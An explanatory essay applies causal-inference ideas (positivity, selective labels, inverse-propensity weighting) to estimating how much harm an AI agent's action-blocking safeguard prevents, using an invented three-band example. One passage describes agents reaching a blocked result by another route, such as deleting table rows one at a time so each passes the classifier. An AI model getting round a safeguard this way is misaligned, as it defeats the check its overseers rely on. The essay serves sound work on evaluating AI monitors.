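# Positivity violations when the most dangerous agent actions are always blocked

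## How blocking an agent's action hides its outcome

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by proposing and executing actions such as shell commands, database writes or messages. Many agents work behind a safeguard, a rule or classifier that checks each proposed action and either lets it run or blocks it. Operators want to know how much damage the safeguard prevents, and the natural evidence is the log of past actions. But the log records consequences only for actions that ran. If the safeguard blocks every action of the most dangerous kind, the log will never contain an example of what such an action does, however long it grows. Statisticians call this a violation of positivity, the condition that every action the rule being evaluated would run had some chance of running while the log was collected.

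Courts and banks faced this problem before AI agents existed. When a court denies bail or a bank denies a loan because of a prediction, no one can then check whether the prediction was right. Much of the vocabulary below comes from research on those settings.

### From proposal to log entry

An agent acts by calling tools. The underlying model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a shell command with particular arguments. Before the call runs, the safeguard processes it with some of the surrounding context and assigns a risk score, which rates how dangerous the action is. A rule then turns the score into a verdict, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes for a coding agent. If the verdict is to run the call, it executes and takes effect. Usually nothing bad happens, but occasionally a call deletes a database table, and someone later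 works out what it cost to restore and adds that figure to the log entry. If the verdict is to block the call, it does not execute, and the agent receives a refusal and moves on to something else.

Each pass through this loop adds a log entry containing the action, its context, the risk score and the verdict. The entry also records the harm if the action was executed, but not if it was blocked. Because the score is assigned before the verdict, every blocked action has one, and it is easy to mistake that score for the missing outcome. If a dashboard shows a thousand critical actions blocked, it is counting high risk scores, and nobody has observed whether any of those actions would have caused harm.

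Harm is hard to record even for actions that ran, since a leaked password may cause damage months later. This problem is separate from blocking, which hides an action's outcome even if the record of executed actions is perfect.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them seen

Each proposed action has two potential outcomes: Y(run), the harm that follows if the action runs, and Y(block), the harm that follows if the safeguard blocks it. Both are defined before the safeguard decides. The effect of blocking the action is the difference between them, which nobody can observe because the action either runs or does not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program and so cannot also spend that year on the standard one.

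An agent's command deletes nothing if it is blocked, so we can set Y(block) to zero by convention. The same convention is used in lending, where an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the outcome after a denial then has a known value and drops out of the analysis. This leaves one unknown per action, Y(run), which the log contains only if the action ran.

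Even when the outcomes of some single actions are missing, one can often still estimate the average outcome. In what Holland calls the statistical solution, some units get the treatment and others do not, and the average outcome among the treated is used to estimate what the average would have been if every unit had been treated. How the units came to be treated matters a great deal, and Holland leaves that to the usual considerations of experimental design. His model requires only that each unit could in principle have been either treated or left untreated. An action that the safeguard always blocks meets that requirement, since somebody could switch the safeguard off, so it makes sense to ask what harm the action would have done. But estimating the average harm this way requires some actions of that kind to run, and the safeguard blocks them all.

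### Selective labels and the bail decision

Data has selective labels when past decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its main example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail by predicting whether the defendant, if released, would miss the court date or commit another crime. The court eventually learns whether a released defendant did either, but it never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

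Recording more decisions does not fill in the missing outcomes. Judges decide millions of times a year whether to detain or release a defendant (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*), but each detention adds another record with the outcome missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows a parable about someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it does not affect whether it rains, so every forecast can be checked afterwards, including forecasts of rain. A judge who predicts trouble and detains the defendant cannot check that prediction in the same way.

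Findings from released defendants may not apply to all defendants, because judges chose whom to release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) formalize this problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be what the file records about a defendant, let Y = 1 mean that the defendant reoffends, and let D = 1 mean that the judge's decision leaves the outcome observable, here by release. The goal is to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of reoffending given the file. A model trained on released defendants instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance given the file and a judge's view that release was acceptable. A defendant with a long criminal record whom a judge released anyway may have had a steady job or a convincing lawyer, while people with similar records who stayed in jail may have had neither. Accuracy measured only on released defendants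 is biased for the same reason. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that scores computed only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where an arrest for murder, or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order, can make a defendant ineligible for pretrial release, leaving the judge no discretion. This is the bail counterpart of deterministic blocking, in which a safeguard blocks every action of a given kind without exception. They conclude that an algorithm cannot learn anything about a group whose members are never released without further assumptions.

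Automated safeguards differ from judges in one way that makes the outcomes of blocked actions easier to estimate and another that makes them harder to estimate. Judges see things that the file omits, such as a defendant's manner in court, and these hidden reasons distort comparisons between released and detained people. An automated safeguard avoids this problem because its inputs are fixed and an operator can log them all. But judges also differ in strictness, and *The Selective Labels Problem* introduces a method called contraction that uses those differences to compare a predictive model with human judges. A deployment with one safeguard and one threshold lacks this variation, so it has no decisions from a more lenient safeguard to learn from.

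### A hypothetical deployment

This example uses the same invented numbers throughout. An agent proposes 100,000 actions, and the safeguard sorts them into three bands by risk score.

| Band | Proposed actions | What the safeguard does | Mean harm per action if run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (low score) | 90,000 | always lets them run | $0.10 |
| B (middle score) | 9,000 | runs or blocks each by a fair coin | $10 |
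| C (high score) | 1,000 | always blocks them | unknown |

An operator might have added the coin in band B to learn whether middling scores go with real damage. Band C is the blocked tail, the proposed actions that had no chance of running. Their mean harm in dollars, m, is unknown.

The convention of counting a blocked action as zero harm ignores retries. After a block, the agent may reach the same end by another route. For example, an agent that cannot drop a table may delete its rows one by one, with each deletion scoring low enough to pass. Anthropic describes blocks that redirect the model to a different approach, so this is ordinary behavior for an agent that is still trying to finish its task. If the log treats the retry as a new proposal, the harm appears under that entry, but the original block is still fully credited with preventing it. The convention assumes what D'Amour calls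 no interference, meaning that the outcome of each case depends only on the decision made in that case, and retries violate this assumption.

A harm value of zero for a blocked action also doesn't include the work lost when the safeguard stops a harmless command. Harm here means damage done by actions, so lost work is counted separately.

### What an operator can read off the log

How well a safeguard works can mean how much harm still occurs, how much harm it prevents, or what share of its blocks were justified. The log shows only the harm that still occurs.

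The total recorded harm is the sum of the harm from the actions that ran. Band A contributes 90,000 × $0.10 = $9,000. In band B, about 4,500 actions ran, with an average harm of $10 each, which adds $45,000. Band C contributes nothing because none of its actions ran. The total is therefore $54,000, regardless of m.

The operator can also use the log to evaluate a stricter safeguard. Ignoring retries, subtracting the band B entries from the total shows that blocking all of band B would have reduced the harm to $9,000. D'Amour encountered this asymmetry as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a proposed AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had granted, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the system would have granted.

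The harm prevented is the expected harm without the safeguard minus the expected harm with it, so it depends on the blocked actions, whose outcomes were never recorded. Band A adds nothing, since its actions run either way. In band B, the safeguard blocked about 4,500 actions by coin flip. The 4,500 that ran are therefore a fair sample of the whole band, and we can infer from their recorded harm that blocking the rest prevented about $45,000. Band C adds 1,000 × m, which brings the total to about $45,000 + 1,000m, but the log contains no information about m. If harm cannot be negative, the total is at least about $45,000. It has no upper bound unless we assume a maximum for the damage one action can do, and the blocked commands might have deleted a scratch file or a company's customer records.

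A block counts as justified here if the action would have done at least $100 of damage had it run. The share of justified blocks can't be worked out from average damage alone, because it depends on how much damage each action would have done. Band B's $10 average could come from 9,000 actions that each cost $10, in which case no block there was justified. It could also come from one action in a hundred costing $1,000 and the rest costing nothing, in which case about 45 of the band's 4,500 blocks were justified. In that second case, the total number of justified blocks is between 45 (0.8% of all 5,500 blocks) and 1,045 (19%), because anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 blocks in band C could have been justified.

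*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) builds its bounds in the same way. It splits a policy's performance into the probabilities of each combination of decision and outcome. The data determine the probabilities of the combinations whose outcome was observed. Each remaining probability can lie anywhere from zero up to the probability of the decisions that hid the outcome. Without the coin in band B, the same reasoning would put the justified share anywhere between 0% and 100%.

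An operator is therefore more likely to notice when the safeguard lets a harmful action through, which causes damage and probably leads to an incident report, than when it blocks a harmless one, which at most annoys a user. D'Amour notes a similar split in lending, where visible errors mostly hurt the lender and invisible ones mostly hurt the applicant. An operator who adjusts the safeguard only in response to recorded harm will probably keep tightening it, and if they do so with outright blocks, each step adds to the actions that are always blocked.

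One could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming the blocks were correct, which would make all 1,000 blocks in band C justified. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose something like this for human experts, accepting their prediction as the true outcome when they refuse a type of case almost without exception. This assumption is often reasonable when knowledgeable people judge cases separately and still agree, though De-Arteaga and colleagues leave the possibility of a shared misconception for later work. It is much weaker for an automated safeguard, because a classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same verdict on the same input, right or wrong. Its consistency is therefore no evidence that the blocked actions were dangerous.

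## The positivity condition and what counts as zero probability

In the example, the operator can use the log to calculate the harm that still occurs, $54,000, but not the harm prevented, which depends on the unknown m. Positivity determines which questions the operator can answer from a log, and it always concerns two policies. The logging policy is the rule for running or blocking actions that was in force while the log was recorded. The target policy is the rule whose consequences the operator wants to estimate.

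Write x for everything the log records about a proposed action before the verdict, such as the command, its context and the risk score. Let e(x) be the propensity, the probability that the logging policy runs an action with record x. Let t(x) be the probability that the target policy would run it. Positivity holds if

e(x) > 0 for every x that occurs and has t(x) > 0.

If the target policy would run an action in a given situation, the logging policy must have had some chance of running it there. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call this full support in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. They study systems, such as recommenders, that choose an action in each situation and observe only that action's result.

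Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show where the condition enters the reasoning. Suppose we want the mean harm of running actions with record x:

E[Y(run) | x] = E[Y(run) | x, ran] = E[Y | x, ran]

The first step replaces all actions with record x by the ones that ran, and the second uses the fact that the harm Y recorded for an executed action equals Y(run). The right-hand side is an average over log entries. If actions with record x never run, there are no entries to average and the expression is undefined.

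Medical researchers usually want to compare treating everyone with treating no one, so they need a positive chance of both treatment and no treatment at every x. If a blocked action counts as zero harm, only the chance of allowing an action has to be positive. The log therefore doesn't need examples of blocked actions in band A, where the safeguard never blocks anything.

### Stricter and looser safeguards

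Whether positivity holds depends on the target policy. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) gives the example of a plan under which women take 5 g of a drug and men take 3 g. If sex is the only covariate, positivity requires only that women have some chance of receiving 5 g and men some chance of receiving 3 g, so it can hold even if no man ever took 5 g.

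The same log can therefore be adequate for one target policy and inadequate for another. In the example, ignoring retries:

| Target policy | Band A | Band B | Band C | Positivity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block B and C | run | block | block | holds | $9,000 |
| Current safeguard | run | coin | block | holds | $54,000 |
| Block C only | run | run | block | holds | $99,000 |
| No safeguard | run | run | run | fails | $99,000 + 1,000m |

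A stricter safeguard only allows actions that the current one already allows at least some of the time, so evaluating it can't violate positivity. Evaluating a looser safeguard violates positivity if it allows any action that the current one always blocks. Blocking only band C is looser than the current rule, but it satisfies positivity because the current rule used a coin flip in band B and allowed about half of those actions. If the current rule had always blocked band B, evaluating this policy would violate positivity too.

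Most safeguards with a fixed threshold don't randomize, so every propensity is either one or zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treat such logging as harder to work with than logging that only lacks some actions. The zero-harm convention makes the problem less severe here, because even a log without randomness is enough to evaluate a stricter safeguard.

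Harm prevented compares the current safeguard with no safeguard, so it always involves the last row of the table. With no safeguard every action runs, so positivity fails if the current rule always blocks any action. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the failure as an overlap between the actions that the logging policy never takes and the actions that the target policy would take. When the target is no safeguard, that overlap is the whole blocked tail. Sachdeva and colleagues measure its size by the share of the target policy's actions that have no support, which is 1,000 out of 100,000 here, or 1%. Those actions' share of the harm may be very different.

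### Zero by rule and zero by luck

A structural violation occurs when a rule makes the propensity zero. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of stroke patients who arrive more than 24 hours after onset, who are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs under current guidelines. Band C is also a structural violation.

In a practical violation, a kind of action could have run but by chance never did. Suppose band B contains just three database migrations and the coin comes up "block" for all of them, which happens one time in eight. The log then has no outcome for a migration, though each had a propensity of one half. With more logging, some migration will eventually run, but no band C action will. Zivich and colleagues treat a structural violation as a problem of identifiability, because even unlimited data would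 leave the answer undetermined, and a practical one as a problem of estimability, because the limit is in the sample at hand.

You can't tell from an empty cell in a table whether the probability is zero or just small. Zivich and colleagues construct a sample in which all 15 people of one type received the treatment, then describe two populations it could have come from, one where people of this type can't go untreated and one where each goes untreated with probability 0.01. They call the second case "unlucky", but 86% of samples of 15 such people from that population would contain no untreated person.

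Seeing all 1,000 band C actions blocked does not prove a structural zero. If each had a propensity of 0.003, there would still be about a 5% chance that none ran. An operator with access to the safeguard's configuration can read the rule there, whereas epidemiologists have to rely on background knowledge of how doctors behave.

Operators should also take the propensity from the blocking rule rather than from a model fitted to the log. Zivich and colleagues point out that logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities, can never estimate a probability of exactly zero. They also try a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When each final group in a tree must hold at least ten observations, the forest's estimates resemble those of the logistic model, but lowering the minimum to five can produce estimates of zero. A fitted propensity above zero may therefore reflect a modeling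 choice rather than any real chance that the action would run.

Near violations lie between these cases, with a propensity above zero but so small that few or no actions of the kind run. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) warns that near violations can have "disastrous effects" on estimates even when positivity technically holds, because precision depends on the reciprocal of the propensity. Zivich and colleagues define positivity as requiring the probability to exceed some fixed ε above zero, so a very small probability counts as a violation. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, add that where data are this sparse, a fitted model's predictions come largely from its structure.

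### Whether true zeros are rare

Ring and Schomaker argue that true structural violations are "extremely rare from an estimation point of view", because a sensible research question concerns a treatment the subject could in principle receive. They find it hard to think of a treatment that is logically possible but impossible under the process that produced the data. Even when a law or a medical contraindication forbids a treatment, someone may not comply, so the probability is extremely low but not zero.

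This is plausible for rules that people carry out. A doctor decides case by case whether to follow a guideline and sometimes makes a mistake, whereas an automated safeguard applies its rule in code every time. Some band C actions might still run if the classifier timed out and let a call through, or if an administrator switched the safeguard off for an afternoon. But such an outage replaces the logging policy for a few hours rather than giving every blocked action a small chance of running. Once the log records when the outage happened, the propensity is one during those hours and zero otherwise.

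At least one case in medicine is hard to reconcile with the claim. In *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery and anesthesia*, Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether anesthesia during pregnancy harms the child's development apart from the effect of the surgery. Their records cover about 16.8 million deliveries. Most of the mothers had no surgery, and none had anesthesia without it. Anesthesia alone is logically possible, but the decision to operate determined both treatments. Pitts and colleagues explain that the usual remedies would either exclude every observation or need at least one case of anesthesia alone. Their own method relies on the strong assumption that surgery affects the child's development only through the complications they recorded.

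For a fixed data set, Ring and Schomaker treat structural and practical violations as the same problem of sparse data, and they are right that labeling the violation doesn't supply the missing data. The distinction matters when an operator is deciding whether to wait for more data, because waiting may help if the zero is due to chance but won't if it is due to a rule.

### A call that gets through once in 10,000

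Suppose the classifier is a language model whose verdicts vary from run to run, and it lets any given band C call through with probability 1 in 10,000. Positivity now holds literally, but in practice this probability is hardly better than zero. Among 1,000 band C calls, an average of 0.1 would run, and there is a 90% chance that none would. To expect 100 executed calls, the operator would need a million band C proposals, or a thousand logs the size of the example.

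Zivich and colleagues discuss the same kind of case with penicillin. Hospitals occasionally give it to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability isn't strictly zero, but one can still call the violation structural. Judging whether such mistakes are common enough to learn from requires knowledge of the subject. There is also no general rule about how much a tiny probability helps. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that below a certain logging probability, removing an action altogether doesn't necessarily reduce the error of the estimate, and that these cases need their own analysis of bias and variance.

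A leak rate of 1 in 10,000 can also arise without any randomness. For example, a classifier might always give the same verdict on the same input but miss about one in 10,000 dangerous calls because of an odd spelling. Given the full text of the command, the propensity is then one for calls with the odd spelling and zero for all others. The leak rate is an average across these calls, none of which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. The calls that got through can represent the rest only under a separate assumption, exchangeability, which here means that the odd spelling is unrelated to how much harm a call does.

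### Exchangeability is a different condition

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines exchangeability as the requirement that exposed and unexposed people have the same potential outcomes on average. Researchers usually need this to hold only among people with the same recorded characteristics. For agents, it means that among actions with the same record x, the ones the safeguard blocked would have done the same average harm, if run, as the ones that ran. Exchangeability fails when something missing from the log affects both the safeguard's verdict and the harm.

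Suppose a human reviewer replaces the coin in band B and, like the bail judges, uses information missing from the record, in this case the work request behind each action. Positivity still holds if every kind of action on record has some chance of approval, but exchangeability fails because the approved actions are safer than the rejected ones.

In band C, by contrast, exchangeability holds if the log contains every input to the safeguard, but this does not help because there are no executed actions to compare with the blocked ones.

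*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* points out that only positivity can be checked directly against the data. The result of the check depends on which details go into x, so finding overlap with one choice of x is not enough.

### Logs from before the rule existed

An operator may have logs from before the safeguard existed, when an older model drove the agent. The operator could run the current safeguard over those logs to find which of the old actions it would now place in band C, and the outcomes of those actions are on record. If the operator pools data from the two periods, the overall propensity in band C rises above zero.

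Using logs from before the blocking rule works only if the period makes no difference to the harm. If the record includes the date, the propensity is one before the rule and zero after it, so positivity still fails for the current agent's actions. Leaving out the date restores overlap but assumes that old and new actions whose records otherwise match would do the same harm on average. The older model may have worked mostly in a test environment, where a mistaken deletion did little harm, while the current one has access to customer data. Backups and permissions may have changed too. Old logs are still evidence about what such commands can do, but applying them to the current agent requires an argument that the harm would be similar.

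Pooling patients who could have received either treatment with patients who could have received only one can have unpredictable effects. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compared two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod, then repeated the analysis including patients who had started natalizumab before fingolimod was available. With weighting, the comparison of relapses hardly changed, but the estimated differences in worsening disability were substantially lower, although the confidence intervals overlapped. When similar patients were matched instead, the disability results changed less and the differences in relapses became substantially larger.

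### A description too coarse to show the gap

In an example separate from the three bands, an agent attempts 1,000 deletions. Of these, 950 remove files from temporary folders, which the safeguard allows and which cause no harm. The other 50 would delete production data, the live records that a business depends on, and the safeguard blocks them all.

Suppose the operator records each of these only as a "deletion". The log then contains one kind of action with a propensity of 0.95, which would pass any check for overlap. The average recorded harm is zero, so the estimated harm of running all 1,000 is also zero. If each of the 50 blocked production deletions would have cost $10,000, the true figure is $500,000. With a million deletions in the same proportions, the estimate would still be zero and would look even more certain.

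Adding the location splits the deletions into 950 with propensity one and 50 with propensity zero, which reveals the positivity violation. The coarse description had replaced this violation with an exchangeability violation, because the location determines both whether the safeguard blocks a deletion and how much damage the deletion would do. It had provided no information about production deletions.

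Leaving a variable out of the adjustment is sometimes legitimate. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) lists this among the possible responses to sparse data, and Ring and Schomaker describe a trade-off between bias from poor positivity and bias from confounding. *A framework for causal inference in the presence of extreme inverse probability weights* (2020) states that positivity has to hold only given the smallest set of variables that secures exchangeability. For example, if a company blocks all deployments during one week of the year, and a deployment that week would do the same harm as in any other, the operator can leave the week out of the adjustment and use deployments from the rest of the year.

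The risk score differs from such details because it determines the verdict and is meant to track harm. If the operator conditions on the score, comparing only actions with similar scores, every action in band C has propensity zero and positivity fails. If the operator drops the score, the three bands merge into one group in which 94,500 of 100,000 actions ran, with an average harm of about $0.57. Positivity now appears to hold, and the estimated harm without a safeguard is about $57,000. But bands A and B would cause $99,000 if every action in them ran, even without band C. The estimated harm prevented falls to about $3,000, although the coin in band B shows that it is at least about $45,000. Dropping the score destroys exchangeability. It would be safe only if the score were unrelated to harm, and then the safeguard would be no better than blocking actions at random.

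## Why propensity weighting says nothing about blocked actions

When a coin flip decides which actions run, the executed actions are a random sample of the whole group, so counting each one twice corrects for the blocking. Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) extends this to any known propensity. For example, an executed action that had a one in ten chance of running counts ten times. The method needs only the recorded outcomes and the propensities, with no model of what makes an action harmful. But it can only reweight outcomes in the log, and the log contains none for actions that are always blocked.

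### How the weights work

With e(x) and t(x) as the chances that the logging and target policies run an action with record x, and Y as the recorded harm, IPW estimates the total harm under the target policy as

estimate = sum over executed actions of [t(x) / e(x)] × Y

In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims derive this formula from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples drawn under another. It multiplies each sample by the ratio of the sample's probabilities under the two distributions.

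To see why the estimate is right on average, take a single proposed action with record x, and let h(x) be the mean harm of such actions if they run. The action runs with probability e(x), in which case it adds t(x)/e(x) times its harm to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

e(x) × [t(x) / e(x)] × h(x) = t(x) × h(x)

The propensity cancels, leaving this action's expected harm under the target policy. Summing over all proposed actions gives the expected total harm, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires exchangeability, which makes h(x) the mean harm of the actions that ran.

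Propensity weighting also relies on positivity, because e(x) cancels only if it is above zero. If an action is always blocked, e(x) is zero and computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. The software raises no error, because the sum covers only executed actions and the weight is never computed. The blocked action's expected contribution is therefore zero, however large h(x) is.

In the running example, suppose the target policy has no safeguard, so t(x) is one for every action. Band A actions always ran and have a weight of one, so they contribute $9,000. The 4,500 band B actions that ran each have a weight of two, so they contribute 4,500 × $10 × 2 = $90,000. Band C contributes nothing. The IPW estimate is therefore $99,000, while the true figure is $99,000 + 1,000m, where m is the unknown mean harm in band C.

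### The part of the total that IPW omits

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the quantity to be estimated into the contribution of cases where the logging policy had some chance of taking the action and the contribution of cases where it had none. Only the first part is identified, meaning that unlimited data would determine it. Here the identified part is $99,000 and the unidentified part is 1,000m. Koo and colleagues make a similar split for treatments such as doses, but their first part covers only the region where positivity holds adequately, so the second can include sparse data as well as true zeros.

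Sachdeva and colleagues state the resulting error in their Proposition 1:

bias = −E[ sum over y in U(x) of π(y | x) × δ(x, y) ]

U(x) is the set of unsupported actions, which the logging policy never takes in situation x. π(y | x) is the probability that the target policy takes action y in x, and δ(x, y) is the mean reward for that action. The bias is the negative of the unsupported actions' contribution to the target policy's expected reward. This follows from the cancellation above, which covers every supported action and no others.

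With harm in place of reward, the bias in the example is −1,000m. The IPW estimate is $20,000 too low if band C actions would cost $20 on average, and $2,000,000 too low if they would cost $2,000.

However, $99,000 is the correct figure for the harm that would occur if the safeguard blocked only band C. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* explains that, without overlap, IPW estimates the value of the target policy restricted to the actions that the logging policy supports. An operator who uses IPW to estimate the harm without any safeguard therefore gets the harm with the most dangerous actions still blocked.

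### Why the missing harm counts as zero

Leaving an action out of a sum has the same effect as including it with a value of zero. Sachdeva and colleagues note that IPW is "inherently imputing reward 0", so its performance depends on where zero lies in the range of possible rewards. If a recommender's reward is one for a click and zero otherwise, zero is the worst possible result, and IPW is pessimistic about items the system never showed. When the outcome measured is harm, zero is the best possible result, so IPW is as optimistic as possible about the actions the safeguard rated most dangerous.

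Sachdeva and colleagues tested this by training policies on artificially incomplete logs made from labeled images and credit card records. Policies trained with plain IPW got worse as more actions lost support. Subtracting 1 from rewards that had ranged from 0 to 1 also hurt IPW badly, even though a constant shift doesn't change which policy is best.

The IPW estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of what zero means. In the running example, suppose an analyst records how far each action's harm falls short of $5,000, so a $10 loss becomes $4,990. IPW estimates a total shortfall of 99,000 × $5,000 − $99,000 = $494,901,000. If all 100,000 actions had been harmless, the shortfall would have been $500,000,000, so the analyst concludes that the harm without a safeguard would be $5,099,000. The same log earlier gave $99,000. The estimate is higher now because IPW counts each blocked action as a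 shortfall of zero, which means a $5,000 loss.

Analysts commonly use shifts like this to reduce random error, subtracting a constant from every outcome before weighting and adding it back afterwards. This doesn't bias the result when support is complete. When support is missing, the constant becomes the value assigned to every unsupported action. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that the result is then no longer unbiased and advises against such corrections in that case.

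### More data makes the wrong answer more precise

An estimate can be wrong because of bias, which is systematic error, or variance, which is random scatter between samples. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* gives formulas for both for IPW. The variance is inversely proportional to the sample size, but the bias doesn't depend on the sample size.

Suppose every action in band B costs exactly $10. Then the only randomness is in how many coin flips come up "run", and the $99,000 estimate has a standard error of about $950. A conventional 95% confidence interval is about $97,100 to $100,900, which excludes the true total whether band C averages $20 (a total of $119,000) or $2,000 (a total of $2,099,000). With a hundred times as many proposals, the standard error per proposed action would fall from about one cent to a tenth of a cent, but the estimate would settle at $0.99 per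 proposed action instead of the true $1.19 or $20.99.

In the extreme case, the logging policy never takes any action that the target policy would take. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* points out that IPW then returns zero every time. The estimate has no variance but contains no information about the target policy.

The same paper finds that in small samples with many possible actions, leaving out a rarely taken action can reduce variance by more than it adds in bias. But the rewards in that analysis are zero or one, which limits how much an omitted action can matter, while the damage from a deleted database has no such limit.

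Theorem 1 of Sachdeva and colleagues concerns what happens when someone uses IPW to choose a policy. Suppose the candidates include the logging policy, and the one with the highest IPW estimate wins. Let D be the largest share of unsupported actions in any candidate. The theorem states that there are rewards between r_min and r_max for which the winner can fall short of the best candidate by at least

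(r_max − r_min) × D

even with unlimited data. They illustrate it with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy with a true value of −0.1 and a bad one with a true value of −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's actions are unsupported and each of those would earn −1, they account for −0.6 of its value. IPW counts them as zero, so the bad policy also scores −0.1 and ties with the good one.

The running example has a similar tie, because IPW estimates $99,000 of harm both for removing the safeguard and for blocking only band C. Blocking also loses some work, so an operator choosing between the two would remove the safeguard. If band C actions average $2,000 of harm each, that choice adds $2 million of harm. The theorem's formula gives the same amount. With harms between zero and $2,000, multiplying the $2,000 range by the unsupported share of 1% gives $20 per proposed action, or $2 million for 100,000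 proposals.

### Two worlds with the same log

Without further assumptions, no method can recover what IPW misses. Suppose band C actions would cause $20 of harm on average in one world and $2,000 in another, and the two worlds are otherwise the same. The agent proposes the same commands in both, and the safeguard assigns the same risk scores and blocks the same actions. Band C outcomes never enter the log, so with the same coin flips the two logs are identical.

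An estimator calculates a number from a log, so given identical logs, it must return the same number in both worlds. The true totals are $119,000 and $2,099,000, which differ by $1,980,000, so any number it returns is wrong by at least $990,000 in one of the two worlds. This holds for every estimator, not only propensity weighting.

Khan and colleagues make the idea precise by calling a probability distribution "consistent" with the truth if it gives the same outcomes where there is overlap and the same recorded features where there isn't. Consistent distributions can disagree about everything else. In *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap*, Cui and Li (2025) prove a general version for weighted averages of treatment effects. If every confounder is recorded, such an average is identifiable if and only if it puts no weight on cases whose propensity is zero or one.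 If it does put weight on them and outcomes are unbounded, it can take any real value. Only propensities of zero matter here, because a blocked action counts as zero harm. The total without a safeguard could be any amount from $99,000 up.

Knowledge from outside the log can still help distinguish the two worlds. A database administrator who sees that most band C commands would delete customer tables would probably favor the second world. That judgment relies on knowing how databases work and what the customers are worth, and the log would be just as likely if the judgment were wrong. Assumptions about how harm varies can also help. Tran-The and colleagues say that offline data can't remove the bias when many of the target policy's actions lack support, except in the special case where the data suffice to learn a reward model for every action. In one of their examples, an action's reward depends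 linearly on the recorded features, so examples in some situations reveal its reward in others. That assumption rules out one of the two worlds.

### Self-normalized weights

Several well-known variants of IPW reduce its random error or correct other faults. Swaminathan and Joachims popularized one after finding that plain IPW could produce absurd results when used for learning. In one of their examples, a system picks one of k possible outputs at random, and every loss is either −1 or −2. A new policy that repeats the logged choices gives each of them a weight of k, so its estimated loss can be −k or lower, although no real loss is below −2.

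The self-normalized estimator divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. Under full support the weights average one, so the change makes little difference in large samples. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes, so it always lies within their range. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the estimate.

In the running example, the weights sum to 90,000 × 1 + 4,500 × 2 = 99,000. Dividing $99,000 by this gives an average harm of $1.00 per action, or $100,000 for all 100,000 proposals. Self-normalizing therefore assigns each blocked action $1.00, the weighted average for bands A and B. Measuring shortfalls from $5,000 now gives the same answer, so the estimate no longer depends on where zero is set. But it assumes that the most dangerous actions are only as harmful as the average action in the two safer bands,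 which is a tenth of the mean in band B.

The range restriction that prevents absurd results also keeps the estimate below the true average in the second world, which is $20.99. If every band B action costs exactly $10 and no band A action costs more, no recorded harm exceeds $10, so no weighted average of the recorded harms can exceed $10 either.

The weights do show that some actions are missing. Sachdeva and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the expected average weight plus the share of unsupported actions equals one. Here the weights average 99,000 / 100,000 = 0.99, and the shortfall of 0.01 matches band C's share of the proposals. This is a useful check for an operator who can't read the safeguard's configuration, as long as the logged propensities are correct and the log counts blocked proposals. But it only measures how many actions are missing, so the average weight is 0.99 in both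 worlds.

### Clipped weights

Clipping limits each weight to a maximum so that a few rare actions can't dominate the estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims note that a lower maximum reduces variance but adds bias. Clipping reduces weights that are too large, so it can't help with band C, which has no weights. The largest weight in the example is two, so any maximum of two or more leaves the estimate at $99,000. A maximum of 1.5 reduces band B's contribution to $67,500 and the total to $76,500, which is further from the truth in both worlds. Sachdeva and colleagues also attribute the failures under deficient support to bias rather than to excessive variance that clipping could fix.

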